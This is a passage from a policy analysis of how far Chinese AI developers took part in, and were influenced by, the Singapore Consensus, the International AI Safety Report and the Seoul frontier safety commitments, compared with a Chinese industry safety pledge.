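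This method is a sensible way to get a hundred people to agree on a long technical document, but the list of contributors doesn't distinguish someone who rewrote a page from someone who read the draft and had no objections. The organisers have not published the comments, so outsiders can't tell whether the Alibaba or ByteDance contributor changed any of the text.

Contributors to the second edition, like those to the first, spoke as individuals and did not commit their employers to anything. But large companies do not usually let staff appear in an official foreign document without permission, so somebody at each of the five listed employers probably gave approval, which is a small sign of goodwill towards the process.

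Parts of the 2026 text are mildly awkward for the companies. Bengio and colleagues warn that users can remove the safeguards from open-weight models fairly easily, and that developers cannot recall weights once they have released them. They want developers to test such models for the worst misuse before release. Alibaba releases the weights of many Qwen models, so an Alibaba employee's name on that advice means slightly more than it would on a general statement supporting safety. However, Bengio and colleagues also praise open models as useful for research and nowhere ask anyone to keep weights private, so Alibaba could accept the whole text and still release its next model on schedule.

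The steering committee and the writing team had the most control over the text. China's share of the top committee rose from two of the eight planners in 2025 to five of the 14 steering committee members in 2026. Xue and Zhang of Tsinghua stayed on, and were joined by Andrew Yao of the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Lab and Tse of Concordia AI. None of the five represented a commercial developer.

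Western companies had no seats of their own either, but the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading American developers, gave them something close to one. The Forum's Chris Meserole moved from contributor in 2025 to steering committee member in 2026. No equivalent body represented the Chinese companies at that level. Chinese influence over the document grew considerably between the two meetings, mainly among scholars, state-backed researchers and Concordia AI.

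### Concordia AI's larger role

In 2025, Tse and Ng were ordinary contributors. The five writing coordinators that year came from MIT, the Canadian institute Mila and Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the agency responsible for the meeting.

Concordia AI took a close interest in Singapore over the following year. In July 2025 it published a study of AI safety work there, which argued that small states can help to shape international norms. According to the programme for *AI Governance in Singapore*, Tse later appeared on a panel with Vanessa Wilfred, an IMDA official who helped coordinate the writing of both editions of the Consensus. Concordia AI also helped to run an IMDA-supported workshop on what the next edition should change. Concordia AI, Safe AI Forum and the Singapore AI Safety Hub published the invitation, *Singapore Consensus on AI Safety Priorities*, which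 offered a chance to "influence research priorities", and 38 people signed up.

By May 2026 Concordia AI had four people in the project. Tse sat on the steering committee. Oskar Galeev was one of three lead writers, with Stephen Casper of Harvard and Sören Mindermann of Cambridge. Ng was a writing coordinator, and she and Jonathan Lee were members of the secretariat. Most of the secretariat still came from IMDA, and one member came from the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit that Tegmark represented that year.

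Concordia AI may have brought the Chinese companies in, though no public document confirms this. It is based in Beijing, knows the Chinese AI industry and gained its new role in the same year that the companies appeared. There are other possible explanations. CAICT, which works closely with Chinese companies, also attended for the first time in 2026 and may have brought them in. IMDA may have sent more invitations. The companies may also have been drawn by the 2026 meeting's new subject, AI agents, which companies were trying to sell.

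If Alibaba came because Concordia AI asked, Singapore deserves less credit, since another host working with Concordia AI might have done as well. Concordia AI is in Beijing and can also talk to Alibaba all year without anyone's help. But Singapore let a Chinese organisation do some of the writing, which a government more worried about appearances might have refused. That may have made the invitation easier for Chinese companies to accept.

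### The report on AI agents

The best evidence of what companies brought to the 2026 meeting is in a companion report that Bengio and colleagues published with the Consensus. The report is about managing the risks of AI agents. IMDA's *International Scientific Exchange 2026* listed the expected rapid spread of agents among the reasons for updating the Consensus.

The companion report sets out ten principles, such as keeping records of what an agent does and making sure people can stop it. It illustrates each with examples from government guidance and companies' own publications. Some of the examples come from Alibaba, Huawei, ByteDance, Tencent and DeepSeek, and others from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. A reader could easily take this as a sign that Chinese companies have begun to follow the Singapore principles.

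The first principle, least privilege, is a good test of that reading. It is an old rule in computer security that a program should have only the permissions it needs. For agents, the writers add that the permissions should change as the task does. Suppose a user asks an agent to book a train to Shanghai. It needs to see her calendar, use the railway's website and, for a minute or so, be able to pay. It does not need to read her medical files, and its permission to pay should end when it has the ticket. With these limits, a criminal who takes control of the agent through a malicious web page can do much less damage.

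Four of the examples under this principle come from Chinese companies:

- Alibaba, with the American firms Cisco and Okta, has proposed a way to check what an agent may do on a user's behalf.
- Huawei Cloud warns customers about OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, because it runs with the user's own permissions. An attacker who takes over the agent can control the whole machine, so Huawei advises running it in an isolated network.
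- Tencent Cloud and CAICT have published a guide that tells organisations to apply least privilege before they put agents to work.
- DeepSeek has described a system that runs many agents at once in separate sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a faulty program can reach.

Two of those companies, Tencent and DeepSeek, are not on the list of contributors. Neither is Zhipu, whose AutoGLM agent appears as an example under a different principle. Citing a company's practice evidently did not require anyone from the company to attend, so a citation is poor evidence that the meeting reached the company.

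Alibaba is the more interesting case because the evidence includes dates. On 25 November 2025, Liu filed the first version of the proposal, *Agent Operation Authorization* (Liu, 2025), with the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. Two revisions had followed by 15 March 2026. *Agent Operation Authorization* (Liu, Zhu and Krishnan, 2026) lists the first two authors as employees of Alibaba and the third as an employee of Cisco.

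*AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a related paper from the same month, has an additional author from Okta and explains how the parts fit together. The system has to recognise an agent's identity across companies' services, apply rules about what it may do, keep evidence that the user agreed, and track permission as one agent passes work to another. In the train example, the booking agent might hand the payment to a second agent, which should be able to make only that payment, and the railway should be able to check that the passenger approved it.

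Alibaba was therefore working on the problem almost six months before the Singapore meeting. If the Liu who wrote the proposal also contributed in Singapore, as the shared name and employer suggest, he most likely brought his work with him and the writers included it. In that case, Alibaba influenced the document. The company also stood to gain, since a proposed standard looks more respectable once an international report has cited it.

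The proposal is also weaker evidence of Alibaba's practice than its place among the examples implies. In March it was still an individual submission that the IETF had not adopted, and a company can propose a standard without following it in its own products. Alibaba Cloud does sell an identity service for agents, which the companion report describes under another principle, but the proposal alone does not show how much freedom Alibaba gives its agents.

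Chinese authorities had taken up least privilege before the meeting as well:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 25 November 2025 | Liu files the first version of Alibaba's proposal |
| 11 March 2026 | China's industry ministry advises users of OpenClaw to apply least privilege and not to give agents administrator rights |
| 15 March 2026 | Liu files the third version |
| 30 March 2026 | CAICT and Tencent Cloud publish their guide |
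| 17–19 May 2026 | The second Singapore meeting takes place |
| July 2026 | The Consensus and companion report appear |

The order of events is almost the reverse of what direct influence would require. Engineers and Chinese officials had both settled on the principle by the end of March, and the Singapore guide recorded it in July. The guide explains that it looked for principles that different bodies had "independently implemented or recommended", and it treats agreement among them as a sign of convergence. That is a reasonable method for a practical guide. But when a principle is chosen because companies already follow it, their compliance cannot show that the guide worked.

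One example in the companion report has a more promising date. Under the principle that people must be able to interrupt an agent, the report cites Huawei's rules for agents on its HarmonyOS operating system. These forbid agents from trapping the user, for instance by disabling the back key or the function that closes a program. The cited version is dated 12 June 2026, just over three weeks after a Huawei employee took part in the Singapore meeting.

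That timing is compatible with influence, but the evidence is weak. Companies update such pages often, and the rule may be older than the date on the page. Three weeks would also be quick for a large company to turn a conference idea into a binding rule for outside software developers. China's internet regulator had published a policy on AI agents on 8 May, ten days before the main conference opened, which gave Huawei another reason to revise its rules. An earlier copy of the page would help to settle the question, because the meeting could not have led to the ban if it was already there in April.

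### How far the companies have moved

None of the large Chinese developers attended the Singapore meeting in 2025, but four did in 2026. Attendance is the first step on the five-step scale, which ends with a changed product. Employees of those four also contributed to a text in 2026, which places them in the lower part of the second step.

The companies could not have reached the third step at this meeting, because neither edition of the Consensus contains a promise for a company to sign. Some have reached the fourth by publishing security procedures for agents, but there is little evidence that the meeting prompted them to do so. Neither edition nor the companion report records a Chinese company delaying, restricting or cancelling a model because of what its staff heard in Singapore.

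The two contributors from CAICT may matter more than the five from companies. CAICT began testing the security of OpenClaw applications in March 2026, and it writes guidance with companies such as Tencent. If its staff learned of a better test in Singapore and included it in that work, the test could reach companies that did not attend the meeting. The first sign of this would be a CAICT test that resembles a recommendation in the 2026 Consensus and has no earlier Chinese source.

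## Chinese companies and the International AI Safety Report

Chinese companies' participation in the International AI Safety Report has fallen, while their participation in the Singapore meetings has grown. One Chinese company, Zhipu, reviewed the Report's first edition, published in January 2025. The second edition, published in February 2026, lists no mainland Chinese company among its reviewers. Three months later, four large Chinese developers took part in Singapore. Chinese scientists worked on both editions of the Report, one of them as their government's nominee. The Report clearly gives its hosts access to Chinese academics, but it is harder to establish whether it reaches the companies.

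### How the Report is made

At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, China and the other countries present agreed to support a shared scientific assessment of advanced AI. Britain, as host, commissioned Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal to lead it. The British press release *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit*, issued for the first full edition, names the UN's climate science reports as the inspiration.

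Britain handles most of the report's administration. Its AI Security Institute, a government body, hosts the secretariat and shares the work with Mila, Bengio's research institute in Montreal. For the 2026 edition, the secretariat had nine people from the British institute and five from Mila, up from eight and two a year earlier.

Britain has also paid for the writing. According to an April 2025 procurement notice, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *International Resource* (2025), the government needed an outside organisation to hire and pay the writers, designers and editors. It chose Mila, Bengio's institute, without a competition because, it said, the writers had to answer to Bengio and only a contract with Mila would ensure this. The contract was worth £720,000 and was due to run from June 2025 to March 2026, according to the department's award notice. The writing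 team had more than 30 people, so that comes to less than £24,000 each.

Canada therefore contributes largely through one institute, Mila, which provides the Chair, part of the secretariat and the employment contracts. The £720,000 came from the UK. The Canadian government has the same formal role as the other participating governments, which is to nominate one member of an advisory panel.

Neither country controls the text, because the rules in *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) give the Chair the final decision on the scope, writers and wording. The panel of nominees from about 30 countries and three international bodies comments on drafts. A nominee who still objects to the near-final version can have the objection recorded in a footnote or appendix, but cannot block publication. Companies, civil society organisations and a group of senior advisers whom the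 Chair selects also review the draft. The writers accept whichever comments they think appropriate. The rules also forbid policy recommendations.

On its page for the first edition, *International AI Safety Report 2025*, the British government claims that there was "no industry or government influence over the content". This is slightly overstated, because a British minister appointed the Chair, who chose the writers, and the secretariat collates the panel's comments and advises on making the text suitable for policymakers. But a British official could not insert a paragraph asking DeepSeek to delay a model. Giving up that power probably helped to keep China involved, since China would have had little reason to provide a scientist for a document that Britain could rewrite. It also meant that Britain could not use the Report's contents in bargaining.

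### The Chinese contributors

The same four people represented Chinese institutions in both editions of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025; Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

| Role | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China's nominee to the panel | Yi Zeng, Chinese Academy of Sciences | Yi Zeng |
| Senior advisers | Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, Tsinghua University | Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang |
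| Writing group | Kwan Yee Ng, Concordia AI | Kwan Yee Ng |
| Industry reviewers | Zhipu | None from mainland China |

According to the British government's notice on the panel, *International AI Safety Report*, members such as Zeng "will share and promote the findings" in their own countries. He has some of the contacts he would need to do this. A report on AI governance from the World Internet Conference lists him as a contributor alongside two people from Alibaba Cloud and two from CAICT, one of whom, Hu Naying, also contributed in Singapore. Zeng could therefore pass a finding to Alibaba's staff without going through a ministry. The list doesn't show that he has done so, since people can contribute to the same document without discussing it.

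Yao, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, and Zhang, both Chinese advisers to the report, knew Bengio before Britain hired him as its Chair. The three launched IDAIS with Stuart Russell of Berkeley in October 2023, according to Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (2026), which Zhang founded. Britain gave people who already worked together an official task, a budget and an audience of governments.

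Ng was the only writer from a mainland Chinese organisation in either edition. The 2026 team also included Scott Singer, so it had more than one source of expertise on China. The Chinese contributors returned for the second edition, whereas most of the Chinese participants changed between the Singapore meetings. However, none of the four took part as a representative of a commercial developer.

### Zhipu and the 2026 reviewers

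Fourteen companies reviewed the January 2025 edition, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Zhipu. Eleven of them also reviewed the 2026 edition, but Zhipu, the photo company Shutterstock and Lelapa AI did not. Seven companies joined, including OpenAI and two South Korean developers, LG AI Research and Naver, bringing the total to 18.

The 2026 edition gives no reason for Zhipu's absence, and neither the company nor the secretariat seems to have explained it publicly. A general Chinese boycott is unlikely, because China kept its place on the advisory panel. The United States left the panel; it had a nominee in July 2025 but is missing from the list in the 2026 edition. The 2026 edition also dropped copyright, privacy and some other topics to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI. That might explain why Shutterstock left, but it does not explain Zhipu's absence, because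 frontier risks should interest a company that builds large models.

Ordinary turnover could explain this. Three of the 14 companies, or about one in five, dropped out, and a country with only one reviewer can easily end up with none.

It is more surprising that no other Chinese company took Zhipu's place. DeepSeek and Alibaba were among the most important AI developers by then, and the International AI Safety Report discusses both. Perhaps the secretariat did not ask them, in which case Britain could do better next time by asking. If it did ask and they refused, they saw little value even in something that would have taken only some staff time.

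Alibaba's and ByteDance's appearance in Singapore a few months later suggests that they might have considered a request. But they may have been less willing to send comments to a secretariat inside Britain's AI Security Institute than to join a meeting that a Beijing organisation helped to run. The British body was still called the AI Safety Institute when Zhipu reviewed the first edition. A Chinese company's lawyers may like the new name less, although there is no direct evidence that it deterred anyone.

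Even Zhipu's part in the first edition was modest. It helped with a text, which is only the second of the five steps. Reviewers do not have to endorse the report, and the list does not show whether the writers used Zhipu's comments.

### Chinese developers in the 2026 edition

The 2026 International AI Safety Report discusses Chinese companies mainly as developers of powerful open-weight models. It describes DeepSeek's R1 as comparable to OpenAI's o1 on several tests, and reports that in August 2025 an Alibaba Qwen model ranked highest among open-weight models on Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard. It estimates that the best closed models are less than a year ahead of the best open ones.

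The first edition had already mentioned R1 in a last-minute note. The writers had stopped work on 5 December 2024, but Bengio added the note to cover later advances, and he cited R1 as a sign that researchers were making powerful models cheaper to run. DeepSeek's influence on the Report is therefore easier to demonstrate than the reverse.

The 2026 edition has much less about Chinese safety practice. It mentions the pledge by 17 Chinese companies, updated in 2025, and China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which offers guidance on classifying and responding to risks. The report groups the framework with other non-binding initiatives.

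The International AI Safety Report gives far more detail on 12 other companies, none of them Chinese. A table summarizes their frontier safety frameworks, in which each developer explains which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Meta, for instance, says it will not release a model that reaches its "high" risk level and will stop developing one that reaches "critical". Naver says it will not deploy high-risk systems.

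The table covers only companies that signed the Seoul commitments, so it would leave out a Chinese developer that had a framework but had not signed. This does not explain why Zhipu is missing, since it did sign. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) names the same 12 companies without limiting the list to signatories, though it gives the total as "at least" 12.

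A comparison of the companies that have frameworks with those that reviewed the Report suggests that closer involvement in the Report would not have led Chinese companies to publish frameworks. Eight of the 12 companies with frameworks reviewed the 2026 edition, but the other four, Amazon, Magic, Nvidia and xAI, are not listed as reviewers. IBM reviewed both editions but is not in the table. The Seoul commitments are a much more likely cause of the frameworks than being invited to review the Report, because they asked companies for this kind of document.

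The 2026 edition gives developers some advice despite the ban on policy recommendations. Like the second Singapore Consensus, it says companies should test open-weight models before release, and it adds that the tests used for closed models are not enough. This advice is especially relevant to DeepSeek and Alibaba, which had no listed reviewer, whereas Meta and OpenAI, which also publish weights, did.

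### Reception in China

China Daily, the state-run English-language newspaper, presented the second edition as a cooperative project in which China had a respectable part. *Experts examine AI's potential risks* (Xu, 2026) covers a Washington seminar on the edition. It lists China among the countries that nominated or supported the experts, and names models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot as having narrowed the gap with closed systems. Under the subheading "Framework highlighted", it mentions the Governance Framework 2.0 and the 17-company pledge. It does not mention that the table of company safety frameworks has no Chinese entry.

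The article is partly flattering, but Xu also quotes the Report's warnings about open weights. Xu also cites Stephen Casper, one of the Report's writers, who says the main obstacles to making open models safe include weak risk management as well as unsolved technical problems. An Alibaba executive could have read a fair summary of the case for more caution in China Daily. But China Daily's English edition mostly serves foreign readers, so the article is better evidence of how China wants others to see its role than of what Chinese managers know.

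Chinese readers have had other ways to learn about the Report. Britain published a Chinese translation of the first edition's executive summary in February 2025. A year later, in *Bengio Leads 2026 International AI Safety Report*, Liu and Yuan (2026) introduced the second edition for a research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai and asked whether the world had become safer since the first. They linked to a longer article on WeChat, the Chinese messaging service. This academic interest is unsurprising, given that the Report's Chinese contributors come mostly from universities and research institutes.

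A citation in a company's own technical documents would be more significant, especially if the company had adopted a specific test from the Report. It is unclear whether any Chinese developer's model report or technical standard contains one. A citation alone would not prove much, because researchers often cite a well-known survey in an introduction without changing their work. The best evidence would be a Chinese company that began testing whether retraining removes its models' safeguards and gave the Report as its reason, when no new Chinese rule required the testing.

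### Whether the companies' absence matters

Defenders of the Report can fairly object that companies were never its main audience. Stephen Clare, one of its two lead writers, told the Washington seminar that the original idea was a shared evidence base for decisions about AI, and the British press release likewise describes it as help for policymakers. Few people would judge the UN's climate reports by how many oil companies commented on the drafts. On this view, the Report's influence in China should be judged by whether officials use it. The best evidence that they do is the remark at the Brookings forum that Chinese law now contains the Report's three categories of risk. The dates are at least consistent with officials having drawn on the Report, since its first edition used the same categories in January 2025.

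This is a good defence of the Report's scientific value, and it makes the list of reviewers a poor measure of the Report's effect on governments. But the lack of reviewers from Chinese companies still makes the Report less useful to governments, which need to know what happens inside companies. The Report itself says that policymakers have little information about how developers test their models. If Alibaba tested every large Qwen model to see whether it could help someone make biological weapons, but published nothing about it, a reviewer from Alibaba could mention the tests during review or point to evidence the draft had missed. Without such a reviewer, a foreign official reading the Report couldn't tell whether the company tested in private or didn't test at all.

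The defence also implies that any influence on companies has to pass through the Chinese government. Because the Report recommends no policies, Chinese officials can use its categories without adopting anything else in it.

Chinese officials also have a newer source of similar advice. In July 2026, a UN scientific panel on AI co-chaired by Bengio released a preliminary assessment. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quoted his warning that science cannot yet rule out catastrophic harm from more capable AI, so Chinese state media will carry his message even when it does not come through a British publication. One of the panel's two Chinese members is Jian Wang, the founder of Alibaba Cloud, according to the Fudan centre CGAIG (2026). He gives the panel a link to Chinese industry that none of the British Report's four regular Chinese contributors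 obviously provides.

Britain has said it will run the Report's secretariat only until governments agree on a permanent international home. If the work moved to the UN, Beijing would probably lose little. Britain's hosting mattered more at the beginning, because the interim version of the Report came out in May 2024, more than two years before the UN panel published anything.

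## From the Seoul commitments to a Chinese industry pledge

In May 2024, South Korea and Britain announced that 16 AI companies had agreed to safety commitments. Seven months later, 17 Chinese companies signed similar commitments in China, though only one of them had signed the first. If the first commitments led to the second, two middle powers changed what companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Tencent were willing to promise, which would be the best example so far of hosts influencing Chinese developers.

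### The Seoul commitments

South Korea hosted the summit that followed Bletchley jointly with Britain. President Yoon Suk Yeol and the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, chaired an online session for leaders on 21 May, and their technology ministers chaired another session the next day. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the 16 companies that signed the Seoul commitments. Nine were American, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. South Korea's Naver and Samsung also signed, and Zhipu was the only Chinese signatory.

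In the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024), each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, which France held in February 2025. The framework would explain how the company tests for severe risks and would set thresholds at which those risks become intolerable unless reduced. If it could not bring a model's risks below the thresholds, the company promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

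These promises were voluntary, with no penalty for breaking them, but their terms were demanding. A company that kept them all would publish a procedure (step four on the five-step scale) and, in the worst case, give up a release (step five).

The people who drew up the Seoul commitments wanted more Chinese companies to sign. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, reports that they approached several before the summit. He adds that the companies' absence did not necessarily reflect a lack of interest. He doesn't name the companies or say whether British or Korean officials contacted them, so it is hard to tell how much credit each host deserves.

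The hosts found support more easily among Chinese experts. Their announcement included praise from Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Brian Tse of Concordia AI. It quoted only one person from a Chinese company, Zhipu's chief executive, Peng Zhang. He spoke of the "crucial responsibility of ensuring AI safety" but did not mention the framework his company had just promised to publish.

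### The Chinese pledge

On 24 December 2024, the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA) launched AI Safety Commitments with 17 signatories. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) described the alliance as an industry body that works closely with CAICT, and called the pledge the strongest collective position that Chinese industry had taken on AI safety.

The signatories include most of China's leading AI developers. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) lists Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, Ant and Volcano Engine, which is ByteDance's cloud business. The start-ups DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI also signed, as did the AI businesses or parent groups of two state-owned telephone companies, China Telecom and China Mobile. Moonshot is the most notable company not on the list.

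Sixteen of these companies had not signed the Seoul commitments. They signed the Chinese pledge either because they found its text easier to accept or because the alliance behind it, which their own industry ministry guides, was harder to refuse.

### The two texts compared

Both texts deal with testing, disclosure and internal organisation. They differ more on security, open-source models and what a company should do about a model that is too dangerous.

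| Subject | Seoul commitments | Chinese pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Assign roles, responsibilities and enough resources | Appoint a head of AI safety and set up a specialist team |
| Testing | Assess severe risks throughout a model's life, using internal and outside testers | Test models before each release or update, with priority for general abilities and performance in fields such as healthcare and finance |
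| Disclosure | Publish a safety framework, report models' abilities and limits, and share more detail privately with trusted bodies | Disclose safety measures, and describe models' abilities, limits and risks |
| Data security | No separate clause | Detect tampering with training data, encrypt operational data and protect users' privacy |
| Infrastructure security | Protect unreleased model weights from hackers and insiders | Monitor hardware and software, simulate attacks and prepare a response to incidents |
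| Open-source models | No separate clause | Take "appropriate safety measures" |
| Thresholds | Define intolerable risks, and do not develop or release a model that cannot be kept below them | Define "realistic safety risk baselines", with no promise to withhold a model |

Singer finds the two texts strikingly similar, with some identical language. In both, companies promise to red-team their models, which means having testers try to make them misbehave, and to tell the public what the models can and can't do. They also promise to do more research on the risks of advanced AI and to use AI on major social problems.

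Singer's comparison makes the testing clauses look more alike than they are. He describes red-teaming in both texts as a way to find severe threats, but the Chinese testing clause does not mention severe threats. It gives priority to how well large models understand, reason and make decisions, and to how they perform in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. A company could satisfy it by checking that a medical chatbot gives sound advice, without testing whether the same model could help someone make a weapon.

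The Chinese text goes further than Seoul's on data and infrastructure. It also mentions open-source releases, which are common among Chinese developers, but lets each company decide which safety measures are appropriate.

The Seoul commitments and the Chinese pledge differ most on thresholds. Suppose a company's tests show that its new model can guide a novice through making a nerve agent, and its engineers can't find a safeguard that works. If the company signed in Seoul and counted this as an intolerable risk, it has promised not to release the model. If it signed only the Chinese pledge, it has promised to have a safety team, test the model, take steps to reduce the risk and tell the public about it, but it has not promised to hold the model back if those steps fail.

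The "baselines" in the Chinese pledge are the nearest equivalent to thresholds. In the Chinese wording of a later version, they are baselines that fit a company's practical needs. Each company chooses its own baselines, and the pledge doesn't specify what happens when a model doesn't meet them.

Singer suggests that officials thought red lines were too restrictive. The Chinese government wanted AI to help the economy and was trying to reassure companies after its earlier crackdown on the technology industry. If he is right, the clause that would have burdened companies most also suited the ministry least.

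### Similar wording as evidence of influence

Singer concludes there are good reasons to believe the Seoul commitments "directly inspired" the Chinese pledge. The commitments came first, and Chinese companies knew about the text because its creators had approached them. Zhipu signed both, so its staff could have explained the Seoul commitments to the people drafting the pledge.

He also sees a familiar pattern in which Chinese leaders, who often want an important policy to have Chinese roots, launch a domestic version in the party's own vocabulary before they join an international one. In 2023, for example, China announced its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the Bletchley Declaration.

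This pattern is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to test. If similar passages are signs of copying and different passages are signs that officials disguised it, no version of the Chinese text could count against the theory, so it needs evidence other than the wording.

Both texts may also have drawn on the same sources. The UK government said the Seoul commitments built on voluntary commitments that American companies had made to the White House, and on the Hiroshima Code of Conduct, a set of guidelines from the G7 group of rich democracies. The White House list of July 2023 already covered much the same topics that make the Chinese pledge resemble the Seoul commitments: red-teaming, reporting on models' abilities and limits, research on risks to society, and the use of AI to tackle major social problems.

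The Chinese pledge and the White House list both mention bias and discrimination among the risks to study, but the Seoul text does not. This is only weak evidence that the pledge drew on the White House list, because Chinese rules on generative AI also cover discrimination.

The main additions at Seoul were the thresholds and the promise to publish a framework built around them, and the Chinese pledge has neither. The two texts are therefore most alike where the Seoul text repeats earlier promises. This considerably weakens the argument that their similar wording shows Seoul's influence, though the Chinese drafters may still have started from the Seoul text and cut the parts they disliked.

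CAICT also knew of American companies' frameworks. When it asked signatories in early 2025 for details of their work, it cited OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, according to Concordia AI. Both policies date from 2023, before the Seoul summit. CAICT made the request after the pledge, so it does not prove that the drafters had read the policies before writing the pledge, but it shows that CAICT could get ideas from sources other than the summit.

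### Chinese origins and motives

The alliance had organised pledges long before 2024, so it did not need to learn how from South Korea or Britain. In 2019 and 2020, its working groups, led by CAICT officials, issued recommendations and drafted an industry self-discipline pledge. Singer writes that this work laid the foundation for Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

CAICT had also been writing about AI safety for years. The preface to its *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a research report on AI safety governance, traces the report's ideas to earlier CAICT publications, including a 2021 white paper on trustworthy AI and a 2022 AI safety framework. CAICT has an obvious reason to emphasise its own earlier work, but the dates show that it was interested in the subject before Britain held the first summit.

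The industry ministry also had new reasons to act in 2024. In July, the party leadership called for AI safety supervision, and in September a national standards committee published an AI Safety Governance Framework. In December, the month of the pledge, the ministry set up its own AI standards committee, with a working group on safety and governance. A voluntary pledge would have helped the ministry show progress and learn what companies were doing before it wrote binding rules. These motives fit the view that influence on Chinese companies reaches them through the state.

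Foreign opinion seems to have mattered too. The pledge's opening passage describes self-discipline as "key to earning the trust of the global community". The alliance released the pledge seven weeks before the Paris summit, by which time companies that had signed in Seoul were due to have frameworks ready. A Chinese delegation could go to Paris with a collective promise from its own industry, even if few Chinese companies had signed the Seoul commitments.

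The pledge's resemblance to the Seoul commitments can be weak evidence of copying, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose copying and independent drafting seem equally likely at first. If 90% of copied pledges would look this much like Seoul's, and so would 60% of pledges drafted independently from the same earlier sources, the resemblance raises the probability of copying from 50% to only 60%.

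An odd phrase in the Chinese pledge that had previously appeared only in the Seoul text would be much better evidence of copying. If three in ten copied pledges would contain such a phrase, but only one in a hundred independent ones, finding it would raise the probability of copying from 50% to about 97%.

Drafts of the pledge would be even better evidence. If CAICT had a version with most of the six commitments before May 2024, Seoul could have had little influence on those commitments. If an early draft contained thresholds and a ministry official later removed them, Seoul would be a more likely model, although the American companies' frameworks would remain a possible source. The drafters could also say which foreign texts they consulted, and the companies that declined to sign the Seoul commitments could say whether they then asked for a Chinese alternative.

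On present evidence, the Seoul commitments probably had more effect on the existence and timing of the Chinese pledge than on its contents. Only one Chinese company had signed the Seoul commitments, which gave the ministry a reason to get more Chinese companies to sign a domestic pledge before the next summit. That would be real influence by the hosts, but it reached most of the companies through a Chinese institution, and the Chinese pledge left out the toughest promise made in Seoul.

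### Zhipu's missing framework

Two more Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined the Seoul commitments on 7 February 2025, just before the Paris summit, along with the American companies Nvidia and Magic (MLex, 2025). Both Chinese start-ups had already signed the pledge at home. Signing a text with official backing may have reassured them that a similar foreign one was safe to sign, but Alibaba, DeepSeek and Tencent did not follow them.

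Zhipu had promised a framework by the Paris summit but did not publish one. In a survey that the Future of Life Institute (2025) published in July 2025, Zhipu described its framework as published, with implementation in progress. A year later, the company, now called Z.ai, told the institute that it had not yet published an official framework. The institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) also records the framework as unpublished, based on evidence up to 3 June 2026, almost 16 months after the deadline.

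The first survey answer was almost certainly wrong. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, did not include Zhipu among the companies with published frameworks in December 2025. Whoever filled in the survey for Zhipu may have been thinking of an internal document or may have misread the question.

Zhipu may do some of what a framework would describe. It told the Future of Life Institute that it could return a model to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours and had held an emergency drill. It also reported a test in which engineers train a model to be good at dangerous tasks to see how much harm it could do. In 2025 Zhipu reported such tests for several risks, including biological, chemical and cyber risks, but in 2026 it listed only deception and autonomy. A published framework would let outsiders ask why the list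 changed.

Other companies have broken the same promise. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names six signatories without a framework: Zhipu, MiniMax, 01.AI, the American company Inflection AI, France's Mistral and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. IBM has only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung has published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

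Still, none of the three Chinese signatories had published a full framework, compared with 12 of the 17 from other countries. If the eight signatories without a full framework were spread at random among all 20, the three Chinese companies would all be among them only about one time in 20. The group is too small to show why the Chinese companies did worse. They might have been waiting for guidance from Beijing, or young start-ups might have had few people to write the document.

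Western companies also have stronger reasons to publish frameworks. California requires large frontier developers to do so, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models asks for something similar. Anthropic and OpenAI had frameworks before the Seoul summit, so the hosts cannot take credit for the first versions. South Korea more plausibly influenced Naver, which published a framework after signing at a summit in its own country, but METR does not count Naver's among the nine frameworks with capability thresholds.

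A published framework doesn't guarantee restraint either. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if a model came close to a red line. Some cited what their competitors might do. Zhipu's failure to publish a framework is easier to see than a company loosening a threshold, but both leave the hosts with less than the companies promised in Seoul.

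The hosts could not force companies to comply, but they could have drawn attention to those that fell behind. The update log in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records the new signatories of February 2025 and nothing later, while METR keeps the list of companies that have published safety frameworks. Public criticism from London or Seoul might have embarrassed Zhipu, but it might also have discouraged other Chinese companies from signing, which is a problem for any host that relies on goodwill.

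The missing framework matters more as Zhipu's models improve. In June 2026, the company released the weights of GLM-5.2. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, judged that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. Two years earlier, Zhipu had promised to tell the public what level of risk would stop it from releasing such a model.

### Follow-up to the Chinese pledge

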